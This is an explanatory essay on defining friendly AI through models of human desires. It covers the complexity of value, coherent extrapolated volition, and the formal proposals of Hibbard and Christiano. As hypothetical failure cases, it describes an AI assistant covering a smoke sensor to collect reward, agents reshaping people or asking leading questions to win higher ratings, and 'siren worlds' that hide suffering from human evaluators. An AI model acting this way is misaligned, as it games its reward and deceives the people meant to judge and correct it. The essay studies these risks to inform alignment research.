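# Defining friendly AI from models of human desires, and the data this would require

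## What friendly AI and a model of human desires mean

Friendly AI is artificial intelligence that is very capable and whose actions are good for people. The definition includes capability because more capable systems can do more harm. A program that sorts email can do little harm whatever its aims, while a system that makes its own plans and carries them out in the world could do a great deal. In one family of proposals for friendly AI, designers would build a model of human desires and have the AI act on it, rather than write down what is good. Such a model is a representation from which one can work out what people want, including in circumstances nobody has asked them about.

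### Where the term comes from

Eliezer Yudkowsky brought the term into use while he worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The name goes back at least to 2000, since Yudkowsky (2001), in the email *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*, recalled pausing a longer paper the previous September to write a small one called "Friendly AI". A near-book-length version followed in June 2001. By 2002 Goertzel, who was developing his own AI system, was discussing Friendly AI as Yudkowsky's theory and setting out a different route to roughly the same goal.

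*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) defines friendly AI as the production of actions that benefit humans and do not harm them, in AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. The definition concerns behaviour, so a friendly AI need not have anything like the human instinct for friendship. It also covers systems far more capable than humans, which rules out any safeguard that works only while the AI is unintelligent or misinformed. *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), a short introduction from Yudkowsky's institute, more plainly defines a friendly AI as one whose actions are, on the whole, beneficial to humans and humanity.

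Friendliness in this sense differs from obedience. Yudkowsky wrote that a finished friendly AI would refuse any request from its programmers that it would refuse from anyone else. Friendliness also requires more than harmlessness, which a machine could achieve by doing nothing. Under his working definition, a friendly AI would cause no involuntary pain or death and would also try to fulfil people's requests.

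### Why its proponents gave up on rules

The best-known rules for machines are Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, from a 1942 story. Under them, a robot may not injure a human being, must obey orders, and must protect itself, in that order of priority. Yudkowsky called them a literary device and rejected "endless lists of proscriptions".

Yudkowsky (2007) gives his reason most clearly in a thought experiment from *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. He imagines a device that resets time until the outcome its owner specified occurs. The owner sits in a wheelchair outside a burning building, and his elderly mother is inside. The device does not take English, so he has to specify something it can measure. He asks for the body matching her photograph to end up as far as possible from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and hurls her into the air. If he forbids explosions, she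 falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. Each ban blocks one path to a result he never wanted and leaves the others open. A human rescuer would have needed none of the bans, because they would not have considered blowing up the building.

Soares (2015) explains in *The Value Learning Problem* that a goal specifies only some features of the world, and a powerful search for the best score will tend to push the omitted features to extremes. Soares's example is computer scientist Bill Hibbard's 2001 suggestion to train a simple system to recognise happy faces, voices and gestures, then have an intelligent system produce as much of what the first one recognises as possible. The easiest way to do that is to manufacture vast numbers of small animatronic dolls. If the designers insist on real humans, the system can drug them, and if the designers then forbid drugs, it can stimulate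 the pleasure centres of the brain. Hibbard later acknowledged the flaw.

Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) argue in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* that choosing carefully where to put a rule does not help much either. A rule outside the AI's goals is an obstacle to achieving them, and a very capable system will find ways around it. A rule within the goals, such as "do not harm humans", needs exact definitions of "harm" and "human", which brings back the original difficulty.

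These examples illustrate a general claim that no short rule captures what people care about, which its proponents call the complexity of value. Yudkowsky's *Complexity of value* (2016) starts from the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many cultures value for their own sake. The list includes life, health, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure and a good reputation, which do not seem to reduce to one another. On this view, finding out facts is different because a few compact principles, such as preferring simpler hypotheses that fit the evidence, carry over from one problem to the next. How long a full description of values would be is a separate question. Yudkowsky concedes that nobody can establish the claim for certain without first settling what makes something valuable. So far, it rests largely on the length of lists like Frankena's and the failure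 of attempts to shorten them.

If the claim holds, writing an AI's goals by hand will not work, but machines already do many things for which nobody can write the rule. Soares observes that programmers can build a system that learns to recognise cats from examples, even though none of them can state what makes a patch of video a cat. In value learning, an AI similarly learns what to pursue from evidence about people.

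### The smoker

Evidence about what people want is harder to interpret than evidence about what cats want. A woman who has smoked for twenty years may decide to stop, tell her family so, and still light a cigarette that evening. This is common. *Quantum Operation of Affective Artificial Intelligence* (2023), drawing on older observations, reports that 85% of smokers plan to stop in the near future and 36% actually stop within the next year. These figures are second-hand and may be rough, but the gap between them is wide.

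A desire is a state that moves a person towards some outcome, whether or not she would endorse it on reflection. The smoker has at least two relevant desires this evening, one for the cigarette and one to be rid of smoking. If she also wishes the craving would go away, she has a desire about her desires, which philosophers call a second-order desire. Muehlhauser and Helm give the example of Mary, who desires cake and wishes she did not.

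A preference is a ranking of one option over another, which an observer usually infers from a choice or a stated judgement. For the smoker, these two kinds of evidence conflict. When asked a week ahead, she says she would prefer not to smoke that evening, but when the evening comes she chooses to smoke.

One standard account of such reversals is hyperbolic discounting, a bias that *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) includes in its model of how people plan. In its simplest form, a benefit of size V that lies t days away counts for V/(1 + kt), where k measures impatience. In an invented example, the cigarette is worth 4 at the moment of smoking, abstaining brings a benefit worth 10 two days later, and k is 1. Seven days ahead, the cigarette counts for 4/8, or 0.5, and abstaining for 10/10, or 1, so she plans to abstain. When she has the packet in her hand, both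 benefits are the same size as before but closer, so the cigarette counts for 4 and abstaining for 10/3, about 3.3, and she smokes.

Her reflective judgement is what she concludes when she knows the facts, weighs her desires against each other and asks which of them should guide her. In this case, she concludes that she should stop smoking. Another equally well-informed smoker might decide that the pleasure is worth the risk, so a reflective judgement does not always favour the healthy choice.

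A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome or history, with higher numbers for those that are wanted more. One function might assign 10 to the history in which the woman never smokes again, 6 to the one in which she lapses tonight and stops next month, and 1 to the one in which she smokes for the rest of her life. Another that assigns a high number to smoking tonight would fit her behaviour this evening better. Both are valid utility functions, and we can't determine from the mathematics which of them describes what she wants.

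A reward function scores situations or actions step by step, and engineers build a learning agent's aims from those scores. Suppose they give a household assistant one point for every hour in which a sensor detects no smoke. The assistant can earn points by helping the woman stop smoking or by covering the sensor. A utility function defined over what happens to her would give it no credit for covering the sensor. Soares similarly argues that a sufficiently intelligent system that pursues a reward signal behaves as intended only until it gains control of the signal, so its designers need to state its goals in terms of outcomes in the world.

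### Predicting the cigarette and knowing what she wants

A model can predict when the woman will smoke without representing her decision to stop. It can estimate the probability that she lights up from the hour, her stress, the packet on the table and her record over the past months, and it might be right every evening. It might be just as accurate for her neighbour, who smokes at the same hours but enjoys it and has no wish to stop. A model fitted only to the times at which people smoke can't distinguish the two women. This matters once an AI acts on the model. If the AI assumes that people want whatever they are predicted to do, it keeps both women supplied with cigarettes, which suits the neighbour but works against the first woman's decision.

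People don't always choose what they prefer. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* lists false beliefs, poor planning and biases such as time inconsistency as causes. For example, one person may smoke because they think filters make cigarettes harmless, while another knows the danger but gives in to temptation. A system that learns preferences from behavior therefore has to infer beliefs and biases together with preferences, and a few observed actions often fit more than one combination of the three.

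Neuroscience offers a possible mechanism. Muehlhauser and Helm describe research on competing valuation systems in the brain: a habit system that repeats whatever brought a reward before, and a goal-directed system that chooses actions by picturing their results. They suggest that only the goal-directed system may hold values a person would endorse on reflection. On that reading, the habit system leads a smoker to light a cigarette, while the goal-directed system leads her to plan to quit. An accurate forecast of her behaviour has to account for both systems, and a model of what she wants also needs a way to decide how much each should count.

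### Three tasks

Building an AI that serves the smoker well involves three tasks. Its designers have to define the target, which could be tonight's craving, last week's plan, or whatever she would conclude with more knowledge and time. They have to gather data to determine what that target is, perhaps from her purchases, remarks, diary and answers to questions. And they have to make the AI pursue it.

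Yudkowsky drew a similar division in 2001 between the problems of content (getting a particular decision right), acquisition (building an AI that can learn friendliness) and structure (building one that is motivated to learn it). He thought only structure was unique to friendly AI. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) wrote that choosing something nice for the AI to do was moderately difficult, and that the hard part was designing a framework for a stable aim that would not wipe out humanity as a side effect. He gave the example of an AI that learns to make humans smile and ends up covering the solar system with tiny smiley faces.

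An AI that knows what a person wants is not necessarily motivated to help her get it, so making an AI pursue a target is a separate task. Soares points out that humans understand that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, yet they use contraceptives without a qualm. Similarly, an AI might model the smoker's wish to stop in perfect detail and use the model to sell her cigarettes. In May 2024, Yudkowsky added a note to his essay on wishes to stress this point, because some readers had taken the burning building as a prediction that advanced machines would fail to understand human values. He replied that his claim was about how much has to go into what an AI values, regardless of what it can predict.

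### Three meanings of "how much data"

The amount of data a model of human desires requires can also mean three different things. The first is the length of a full description. For the smoker, this would include everything relevant, from her lungs and her budget to the friends she meets on the balcony, and its length wouldn't depend on how many questions she was asked. The second is the number of human judgements a learner needs, where one judgement might be her answer that she would rather go to bed irritable than smoke. The third is the variety of people and situations those judgements cover. Ten thousand answers collected at a stop-smoking clinic on Monday mornings would not cover Saturday nights or the contented neighbour, who never visits the clinic.

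A learner can have enough examples but too little variety among them, as an old machine learning story illustrates. An army trains a network to spot tanks among trees. The network does well even on photographs held back from training, but fails on new ones. All the pictures with tanks came from one day and all those without from another, and the network had learned to distinguish the weather. More photographs from the same two days would not have helped. Muehlhauser and Helm quote a version in which the tanks were photographed on a sunny day, while in the version told by Soares, who calls the story a parable, the day was cloudy.

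Value learning could fail in the same way, and the failure could be harder to catch. Soares imagines a training set that rates real happy people high and real suffering low, but contains no lifelike dolls because nobody thought to include them. The learner may rate such dolls as highly as happy people. Yudkowsky connects this problem to how long a full description of values would be. If values consist of many independent details, even a very large set of labelled examples may leave some of them unspecified.

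### Five positions

Proposals differ mainly over what the AI's target should be and which data could determine it. Yudkowsky would have the AI act on people's extrapolated volition, roughly what they would want if they knew more, thought longer and were more the people they wished to be. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed defining the target as the answer a simulated person would give after thinking for a very long time. The computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell developed inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward function that would explain observed behaviour. Matthew Barnett, who writes on AI risk, argues that language models have already learned much of the needed understanding of human values from text. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky doubted that people have well-defined wishes to model, and wrote "Our goals themselves are ambiguous" in a passage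 that Muehlhauser and Helm quote.

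## Defining friendliness by what people would want on reflection

In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed a target he called coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV. A person's volition is what they want, which can differ from what they decide. Extrapolating it means working it out from a model of the person. The AI acts only where the extrapolated volitions of humanity cohere, or roughly, agree.

### Fred's two decisions

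Yudkowsky introduces volition with the example of Fred, who faces two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses it is there, but it is in box B. Handing him box A would respect his decision but would not get him the diamond. If he had known where the diamond was, he would have asked for box B, so his volition is for box B. This still leaves open how to help him. A helper could tell him where the diamond is, open both boxes, move the diamond to box A, or let him make the mistake so that he takes more care next time.

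Yudkowsky uses the word "dynamic" for the procedure that estimates a volition. Its input might be a complete readout of Fred's brain or an approximate model of his mind, together with facts that the AI knows and Fred doesn't. In the diamond case, the procedure simply replaces one false belief with a true one and estimates what Fred would then choose.

In a harder case, Fred decides to murder Steve. Fred says that Steve hurts people and someone has to stop him. The AI inspects Fred's mind and finds that he hates Steve and that his talk of protecting others is a rationalisation. It also finds that Fred believes hatred never justifies killing, and that he hopes to become someone who hates nobody, a wish that would grow stronger over the years. When the AI extrapolates a Fred with less hatred, that Fred is horrified by the plan. Yudkowsky concludes that the murder is not part of Fred's volition.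 This result depends on Fred's own wish about what kind of person to be, much as the smoker's wish to lose her craving counts against the craving.

The full definition is based on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster (which includes thinking more cleverly), were more the people they wished they were, and had "grown up farther together". The last condition is included because people form their views in company, and someone extrapolated alone would become a different person. Before applying these changes, the procedure determines which of their desires people would want it to take into account.

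### When the AI should hold back

Yudkowsky proposed three measures of how far to trust an extrapolation:

- Spread is unpredictability. Fred might have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, and nothing the AI can compute would narrow that down.
- Muddle is self-contradiction. Fred would refuse the banana if he got one and complain if he didn't.
- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the present person. Fred would accept box B as soon as he heard the facts, which makes it a short distance. His change of heart about Steve is a medium distance, the kind that can take long education and argument to explain. At a long distance, the present person would find the volition incomprehensible.

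He called these measures ad hoc and gave no formulas for them. When spread and muddle are too high, the AI leaves the question open and calls a programmer, suspends itself, or shuts down in a controlled way.

Coherence is strong agreement among many clear, predictable volitions, without strong opposition. Unlike in a majority vote, a firm preference held by 10% of people could outweigh a weak and muddled one held by 60%. Preventing something takes less agreement than bringing it about, and as predicted volitions get further from people's present selves, support for an action loses weight faster than opposition to it. Yudkowsky gives the example of an 80% chance that people's remote future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive could follow. He thought this a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying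 existing cheesecakes.

He had doubts about these rules before he published them. CEV is meant as a starting procedure, used mainly to work out what people would want to replace it with. Rules that require compromise could make it too hard to replace, so he came to see them as optional features of a society that people might choose to live in. The proposal therefore has no settled threshold for action.

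### The older idea of an ideal adviser

Philosophers had long defined a person's good by what a better-informed version of them would want. Muehlhauser and the pseudonymous crazy88 trace the idea from Henry Sidgwick in 1874 through John Rawls and John Harsanyi to Peter Railton in 1986. Muehlhauser and Helm also cite Richard Brandt, who asked which desires would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the facts, and Michael Smith, who asked what a fully rational version of a person would advise.

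Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, reconstructs the steps that lead to Railton's view. On the simplest theory, whatever a person desires is good for her, but she may desire a drug without knowing that it harms her. On a second theory, what is good for her is what she would desire if she had the facts. This theory also fails, because the informed version of her is a different person with different needs. For example, someone who already knows every film's starting time doesn't want to look one up. Railton therefore asks what the informed self would want the actual person to want. A smoker's informed self who no longer craves cigarettes has no use for nicotine patches, but she might well want the actual smoker to use them.

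Railton's theory defines a person's good, while CEV is a way for an AI to estimate it. Muehlhauser and crazy88 argue that this makes CEV easier to defend, because a definition must be right in every case, but an estimate can be useful even if it has some errors.

Muehlhauser and Helm recommend ideal preference theories as a basis for machine ethics. People are often unhappy with their own desires, they observe, because evolution and culture shaped those desires by accident. An AI that acted on people's present values would halt moral progress, whereas one that acted on what they would want on reflection would leave them room to improve. Reflection may also remove contradictions within a person, make values simpler, and bring people's values closer together. In their example, Johnny wants to worship Jesus and Abir wants to worship Allah, and their desires may converge once both learn that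 neither exists. The argument makes the approach worth studying but doesn't show that it works, since most of these advantages are only possibilities. Muehlhauser and Helm list as open questions which procedure to use, whether it gives a unique answer, and how far people would converge.

### Can one informed self compare all lives?

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the approach is unworkable, and Connie Rosati raised similar doubts in 1995. An adviser who ranks the lives open to a person has to know what living each one is like. Some lives can be judged only by living them, yet living one can make it impossible to judge another without bias; someone who has spent forty years in a monastery, for example, does not experience city life as someone without that history would.

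Sobel considers an adviser who lives each life in turn, forgets it before the next, and recovers all the memories at the end. He objects that remembering a life from a changed point of view may be too unlike living it, and that the process could drive the adviser mad. An adviser used to perfection might also decide that the actual person would be better off dead, as someone might think they would be better off dead than living with a severe brain injury. And because people change, each person has many possible advisers, who may disagree.

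In reply, Muehlhauser and crazy88 suggest a parliament, an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The AI simulates many versions of the person, starting from different ages and developing along different paths, and lets them vote and trade. No version has to live every life, so none needs amnesia, and they can settle disagreements by voting. Muehlhauser and crazy88 concede that no member could compare every life, and that a random selection might pick insane versions if most paths led to insanity. They also doubt that the parliament resolves the "better off dead" objection. A possible fix is to have each member judge how well life goes for the actual person, rather than how far it falls below the member's own.

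A parliament helps less with order effects. If each experience colours the next, two advisers could have the same experiences in a different order and reach different conclusions without either making a factual mistake. Yudkowsky would count the disagreement as spread and keep the person's options open. The designers still have to choose which paths to simulate and how to weight them, so their choices partly determine what the definition was supposed to determine. Yudkowsky granted that different starting procedures might each lead to a different final definition, each best by its own standard, and he was content with any that gave people a good place to live.

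Shemmer also objects that a fully informed adviser need not be kind. A person's informed self might want leisure for herself and hard work for the actual person. Requiring her to be benevolent would make the theory circular, because benevolence means wanting what is good for someone, which is what the theory is meant to define. In another of his cases, the informed self undergoes a religious conversion that the facts permit but do not require, and wants the actual person to convert too, though the actual person seems to have no reason to. Yudkowsky partly answers these objections by requiring each step of the extrapolation to start from the person's present judgement about what would count as an improvement. This gives the actual person some control over who advises her, provided she has a settled view of which changes she would welcome.

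### People whose reflection ends somewhere cruel

Yudkowsky considered a world in which only 20% of people care about fairness after extrapolation. The other 80% might allow anyone with enough computing power to create conscious beings and torture them, since they would lose nothing by it. He called this a real possibility under his own design. He thought it unlikely that most people have no wish to be better, but called his argument for this "worthless reasoning".

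He still refused to write a list of rights into the starting procedure. He expected to get at least three rights in ten wrong, and thought that programmers who fixed the outcome in advance would be taking over the world. He did allow them to appoint a "Last Judge", one person who looks at the predicted outcome and can only approve or veto it. The judge's shock would be only weak evidence that something had gone wrong, because Americans of 1800 would have been shocked by the America of 2000, including by changes that most people now welcome.

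A later restatement, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, adds a fallback. The AI extrapolates everyone, then separately extrapolates the people who contributed to the project and lets them accept or reject the first result as a whole. If they reject it, the AI extrapolates everyone again, leaving out any part of a person's decision-making that would ignore other people's welfare if it had unchecked power. If the contributors reject that result too, the AI shuts down. This guards against a cruel majority, but it gives the project's contributors a veto that nobody else has.

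A cruel minority could exploit the bargaining rules. In Bostrom's original parliament, if members fail to agree, one chosen at random becomes dictator. Thomas Cederborg pointed out that this gives power to a minority of 1% who sincerely want everyone else to suffer. Suppose the other 99% rate that suffering at −100, a good future at +1 and an empty one at 0. For them, a random dictator is worth 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100), or −0.01. They would prefer an empty future, so the 1% can demand every resource in return for doing no harm. In a note added to Arbital in 2023, Yudkowsky accepted the point and wrote that anyone who could not reliably spot such a flaw, possibly including himself, was not smart enough to implement CEV.

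### Whether different people would agree

Yudkowsky expected extrapolation to shrink many disagreements, because they rest on factual mistakes, poor reasoning or impulses that people would rather not have. He also thought that the hatreds of Israelis and Palestinians who hate each other would cancel out, while the goodwill of people like Gandhi and Martin Luther King, who wished everyone well, would add up. These arguments support expecting some agreement, but not any particular amount. He accepted that humanity might turn out to want nothing coherent, and insisted that an AI should never force an answer.

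Partial agreement may be enough. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone would want an AI not to turn them into paperclips, though they might never agree on pizza toppings. The AI would prevent the former and let people choose their own toppings. If a procedure found no agreement even about the paperclips, its designers should suspect that the procedure was flawed. But they could not safely keep trying new procedures until one passed, because after a dozen attempts, the one that passed would probably still have flaws that they couldn't see.

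The answer also depends on whose volitions count. Arbital proposes including everyone now alive, because this is a simple boundary that people could accept without a fight. A commenter on the page replied that others could as easily propose everyone who has ever lived, or weights based on present influence. Equal weights would also sharply reduce the influence of most researchers, investors and regulators, which could cause the conflict the proposal is meant to avoid.

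### Whether human preferences are the right target

Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, doubt that an AI should aim at human preferences. Some people are sadists, and they think humanity's moral record suggests that an AI aligned with humanity's preferences could cause a catastrophe as easily as prevent one. They also examine arguments that evolution undermines our values. If you learned that someone had given you a pill to make you believe baobab trees are native to Australia, you would lose your grounds for the belief, even though it might still be true. According to these arguments, natural selection similarly shaped our values without regard to whether they were correct.

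Extrapolation can address some of this criticism, because people who learn where a value came from may give it up. Dale and Saad accept that idealised preferences could reflect such evidence. Yudkowsky argues that anyone who calls humanity rotten is applying a standard that a human mind produced, and CEV extrapolates that standard too. The disagreement is about what makes a value correct. If correctness depends on what people would endorse after reflection, CEV has the right target. But if moral truths hold whatever anyone thinks, reflection that starts from distorted values may never reach them. Dale and Saad call the evolutionary arguments extremely controversial, so these arguments give reason to doubt the target but fall well short of refuting it. But an alternative goal, such as benefiting all sentient beings, is much harder to measure than a preference.

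### The data this definition needs

A reader asked Yudkowsky whether the AI would treat the wishes of present and past people as a data set and extend the trends. He replied that he meant a detailed model of each person's mind. The model would have to predict what that person would think after gaining new knowledge, reflecting for a year, or growing up for fifty more years.

A list of present desires does not show what people would want on reflection. Two smokers might answer every question identically today, yet a year of reflection might lead one to quit and the other to carry on with a clear conscience. To tell them apart, the AI would need evidence about how each of them changes their mind, such as which arguments have moved them before and which past changes they regret. Records of people before and after they learned something would help predict small changes. There are no records of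 the largest changes, such as those an extra fifty years of life might bring, because nobody has lived those years. The AI would have to predict them from a general theory of how minds develop.

Yudkowsky thought the model might not need to be precise about individuals. The AI might be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would agree on some proposition without knowing which people they were. If CEV only had to provide emergency help, rough models built from very little information might be enough to predict some of what people would want. A sufficiently detailed simulation of a person might itself be a person, so the AI might have to avoid such simulations. This would limit how accurately it could predict individuals, and he worried that it could bias the results.

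More data about people's minds would not settle what instructions such as "know more" and "extrapolate a human" mean. Arbital points out that even these phrases seem to involve value judgements, so the AI might first have to learn from people what they mean by them. Partly for this reason, Arbital recommends coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) only for a later system, after a first one built for limited tasks.

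## Defining friendliness by questioning a simulated person

Yudkowsky described coherent extrapolated volition in English, but several researchers have tried to define this kind of target mathematically. In most of their proposals, a formula picks out a model of a person, and the AI's goal depends on how that modelled person would answer a question.

### Hibbard's two agents

In *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, Hibbard (2012) expects machines to learn human values more accurately than people can write them down, because translation programs that learn from large samples of real language outperform those that follow linguists' rules. This creates a circular problem: only a powerful AI could learn human values well, but a powerful AI is safe only if it already knows them. Hibbard addresses this by dividing the work between an agent that observes and an agent that acts.

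The observing agent receives a history h0, which is a record of all actions and observations up to some moment. It searches for the program q that best explains the record:

model = the program q with the largest value of P(h0 | q) × 4^(−|q|)

P(h0 | q) is the probability that q would produce those observations in response to those actions, and |q| is the length of q in bits. Each extra bit divides the score by four, so a longer program scores higher only if it makes the observations much more probable. Hibbard gives the example of a program that outputs 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, whatever happens. The probability that it produces the observations 1, 0, 1 is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.128. Suppose another program is two bits longer and always produces exactly 1, 0, 1. Its probability is 1, but the two extra bits divide its score by 16. The shorter program therefore scores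 higher, by a ratio of 0.128 to 0.0625.

The search always ends. There is always a program that lists the recorded observations, and if it is n bits long, it scores 4^(−n). Every longer program scores less, so the agent has only a finite number of programs to check. That number would be far too large for any real record, and Hibbard (2019), in *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*, calls the design "not practically computable".

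An accurate model of people requires a record of how they respond to actions, but for safety the observing agent must not act. Hibbard instead has many separate surrogate AIs communicate with every person in words and images. The data cover everyone's interactions with the surrogates, each other and the physical objects around them, over a period that the designers choose. The observing agent then reports its model. Hibbard proves that it will report accurately and do nothing else, because the record is complete before the report and the agent never predicts the report's effects. The proof doesn't cover the surrogates, which Hibbard assumes are safe and about as capable as humans, so part of the original safety problem remains.

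### How the acting agent scores a future

The acting agent uses the model to estimate how people would rate each possible future. It connects two copies of the model, one in its present state and one in the future state. A modelled person in the present copy explores the future copy for a short time through sights and sounds, then gives it a rating w between 0 and 1. The model involves chance, so the same person may answer differently on different runs. The agent averages over the runs that produce an answer within a time limit:

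person's rating = Σ P(run) × w(run) / Σ P(run)

Suppose a person has a 30% chance of answering 0.2, a 50% chance of answering 0.6 and a 20% chance of not answering in time. The rating is (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) / 0.8, or 0.45. Since the agent can't be certain of the present state either, it repeats the calculation for each state that fits the record and weights each result by the probability of that state.

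It then combines the ratings of the N people on its list:

utility of a future = Σ f(person's rating) / N

The function f rises from 0 to 1, but less and less steeply, which makes it concave. This gives the agent more credit for raising a low rating than for raising a high one by the same amount. For example, if f(x) = (3x − x²)/2 and the only two people in a world both rate a future at 0.5, its utility is 0.625. If they rate a second future at 1 and 0.1, its average rating is higher, at 0.55, but its utility is only about 0.57. The agent therefore chooses the first future, in which neither person does badly.

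Finally, the agent has to choose actions without knowing exactly which future will follow. The utility u(h) of a history is the average utility of the futures that fit it, weighted by their probability. The value v(h) also counts what comes afterwards:

v(h) = u(h) + γ × (expected value after the best available action)

Hibbard recommends setting γ just below 1, so that distant consequences count almost as much as immediate ones.

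### Why the ratings come from people as they are now

The agent could instead ask each modelled person in the future how well their life was going. Hibbard rejects this because the agent could then get high ratings by changing people. It might turn the smoker who wants to stop into someone like her contented neighbour, who would rate a future full of cigarettes at 1. If the rating comes from the smoker as she is today, the agent gains nothing by changing her later, and she can rate the future lower because of the change. In 2019, Hibbard called it an interesting question how present people would rate futures in which their values had changed.

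*Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) describes a subtler way to influence the answers. An advanced agent that learns its values by asking questions could choose whom to ask, wait until they were tired, use ambiguous words or ask leading questions. Hibbard's formula limits this by fixing both the question and the people who answer it.

He also wants the acting agent to relearn its model periodically, perhaps at every step, so that it keeps up as people change. This weakens the protection, since each update uses ratings from people whom the agent may already have influenced. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, treats Armstrong's problem as one case of a wider conflict between an agent's utility function and the way its designers define that function. He proposes agents that model themselves to avoid this conflict.

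The designers fix the list of people when they create the acting agent, and the agent uses the same list for every future it considers. Otherwise the agent could raise the average by creating many people who are easy to please. But a permanent list would leave out everyone born later. Hibbard suggests that the people on the list could decide by consensus whom to add, though he warns that changing the utility function this way carries its own risks.

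CEV is based on what people would want after reflection, whereas this design uses the ratings they would give as they are. If Fred plans to murder Steve, he would rate a future without Steve highly, and the design would count that rating without adjusting for his hatred. The concave function protects Steve somewhat because his own very low rating counts heavily, but it protects him less if a million people hate him.

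Hibbard argues that the agent would never cause human extinction, since every sane person would give extinction a rating close to zero. His argument assumes that the modelled people notice what is wrong with a future during a short tour. In *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*, Armstrong imagines a future that seems better the longer someone inspects it, while the AI hides immense suffering in parts too complex for a human to follow. An agent that searches many futures for the highest rating will tend to find those that make the best impression on visitors. Most of these may also be good to live in, but a high rating can't guarantee it.

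Hibbard offers no proof that the acting agent avoids all unintended behaviour. He concedes that looking at a future differs from living in it, and that human preferences don't meet the conditions for a utility function. He assumes that a rating of 0.7 means the same for everyone, because he knows of no better way to compare people. He later called the concave function "a hack", though he defended it using Rawls's theory of justice. In his book he describes the design as "collectivist and intrusive", which goes against his somewhat libertarian instincts.

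### Christiano's person with an unlimited computer

The method in Christiano's *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012) needs detailed data about only one person. Indirect normativity is Bostrom's term for defining an AI's goal through a process that would work out what is good. Christiano's *Indirect decision theory* summarises the idea by defining the utility of a world as how good he would judge it to be after an idealised process of reflection.

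To make this precise, Christiano starts with a record of a person's inputs and outputs, such as what they see and how they respond. The version that he and others discussed under his post *Formalizing value extrapolation* also used images of brain activity. He then defines the person as the simplest model that fits the record. He also defines an imaginary computer with unlimited time and memory, which is easy because a formal specification of an ordinary programming language with no memory limit would be enough.

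In the hypothetical environment, the modelled person can use this computer. They would probably begin by making themselves a pleasant place to live and creating company, perhaps copies of themselves or simulations of other people. They could then spend as long as they liked working out what the real AI should do. At the end, the process produces a single number, which the real AI tries to maximize.

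A number can guide an AI because the simulated people can simulate the AI too, and could return a high number if it protects the real world and a low one if it does harm. A commenter worried that the AI's behaviour might then influence the people who set its standard, so that they chose one that was easy to meet. Another commenter replied that the process should take no input from the AI at first, and that the simulated people should simulate the AI only once they knew how to do so safely.

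Christiano wrote of his proposal, "I don't think it's an adequate solution to the AI control problem". He claimed only that, to his knowledge, it was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He wouldn't have wanted anyone to run an AI with it. Stating the goal precisely was useful because critics could raise equally precise objections, and they raised many.

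### What the shortest program describes

The simplest model that fits a record of someone's behaviour may not be a model of that person alone. Christiano's *Hazards for formal specifications* (2011) concerns definitions that rely on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. A brain takes a vast amount of detail to describe, but the laws of physics and the starting state of the universe might have short descriptions. The shortest program that reproduces someone's behaviour may therefore simulate the whole universe and point to the person's location. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, an essay on prediction with short programs, lists several ways to predict what someone will type next, such as simulating the person and their surroundings, the entire Earth, or the entire universe. All of these could fit the record, but there is no obvious way to take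 the person out of a simulated universe and put them in front of an unlimited computer.

A program could also fit the record by simulating a far more powerful being that is itself simulating the person. Such a being could alter what the person experiences, or control the result, without the person realising. A subject who knew that others were trying to model their behaviour might also act to influence the model. Different measures of complexity may solve one or another of these problems, but Christiano had no general solution.

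Other critics worried that minds are so fragile that even a small, ordinary error in a model of a person could make it behave nothing like them. In a comment on *What is paul-boxing?*, Christiano replied that this fragility makes a person easier to specify, because if a small mistake in a model leads to bad predictions, observations of the real person will quickly rule that model out.

The reply works for mistakes that affect the recorded behaviour, but it doesn't help with a model that matches every observation and goes wrong only in the hypothetical environment, because there is no real person there to compare it with. If two smokers would begin to differ only after a year of reflection, a model of one could pass for a model of the other until then.

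In the same comment, Christiano added that designers shouldn't try to specify values directly through a definition of a mind. He thought a rough description of people could be enough to say "do whatever it is that people want", and to recommend asking them when the time comes. He considered such a target much less fragile.

### When the simulated person goes astray

Even a perfect copy of a person might reach a bad conclusion. One commenter on Christiano's post imagined kidnapping Christiano and shutting him in a box for life to answer a moral question with an obvious answer. Christiano might grow resentful, become mentally ill after ten years and give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that the simulated person would have unlimited resources and company, so the situation would be far less grim than being locked in a cell.

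Unlimited resources also create problems. The commenter pointed out that someone with complete control over their surroundings might create an attractive companion, then further pleasures, and put off the task forever. Small early choices about the environment could also have large effects on what the person later became. Christiano himself suggested that people who discovered they were hypothetical might change their minds about how much hypothetical people matter. If human values are largely selfish, the simulated people might direct the AI to serve them instead of the people outside. Someone could also accidentally start a calculation that never ends. A time limit of a million years would catch most such mistakes but also rule out the very long calculations that Christiano wanted to allow.

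Armstrong concludes from such cases that if people can already describe ways in which the process could fail, its result can't be the definition of human values, because they are judging it by some other standard. Defenders answer that the simulated people could think of the same failures, isolate part of the process, examine it from outside and correct it. Armstrong replies that he thought of some of the problems himself and doesn't trust an idealised stranger to notice them, at least not before the stranger has changed too much to care. Including many different people would help, but social pressures could then lead the whole group astray.

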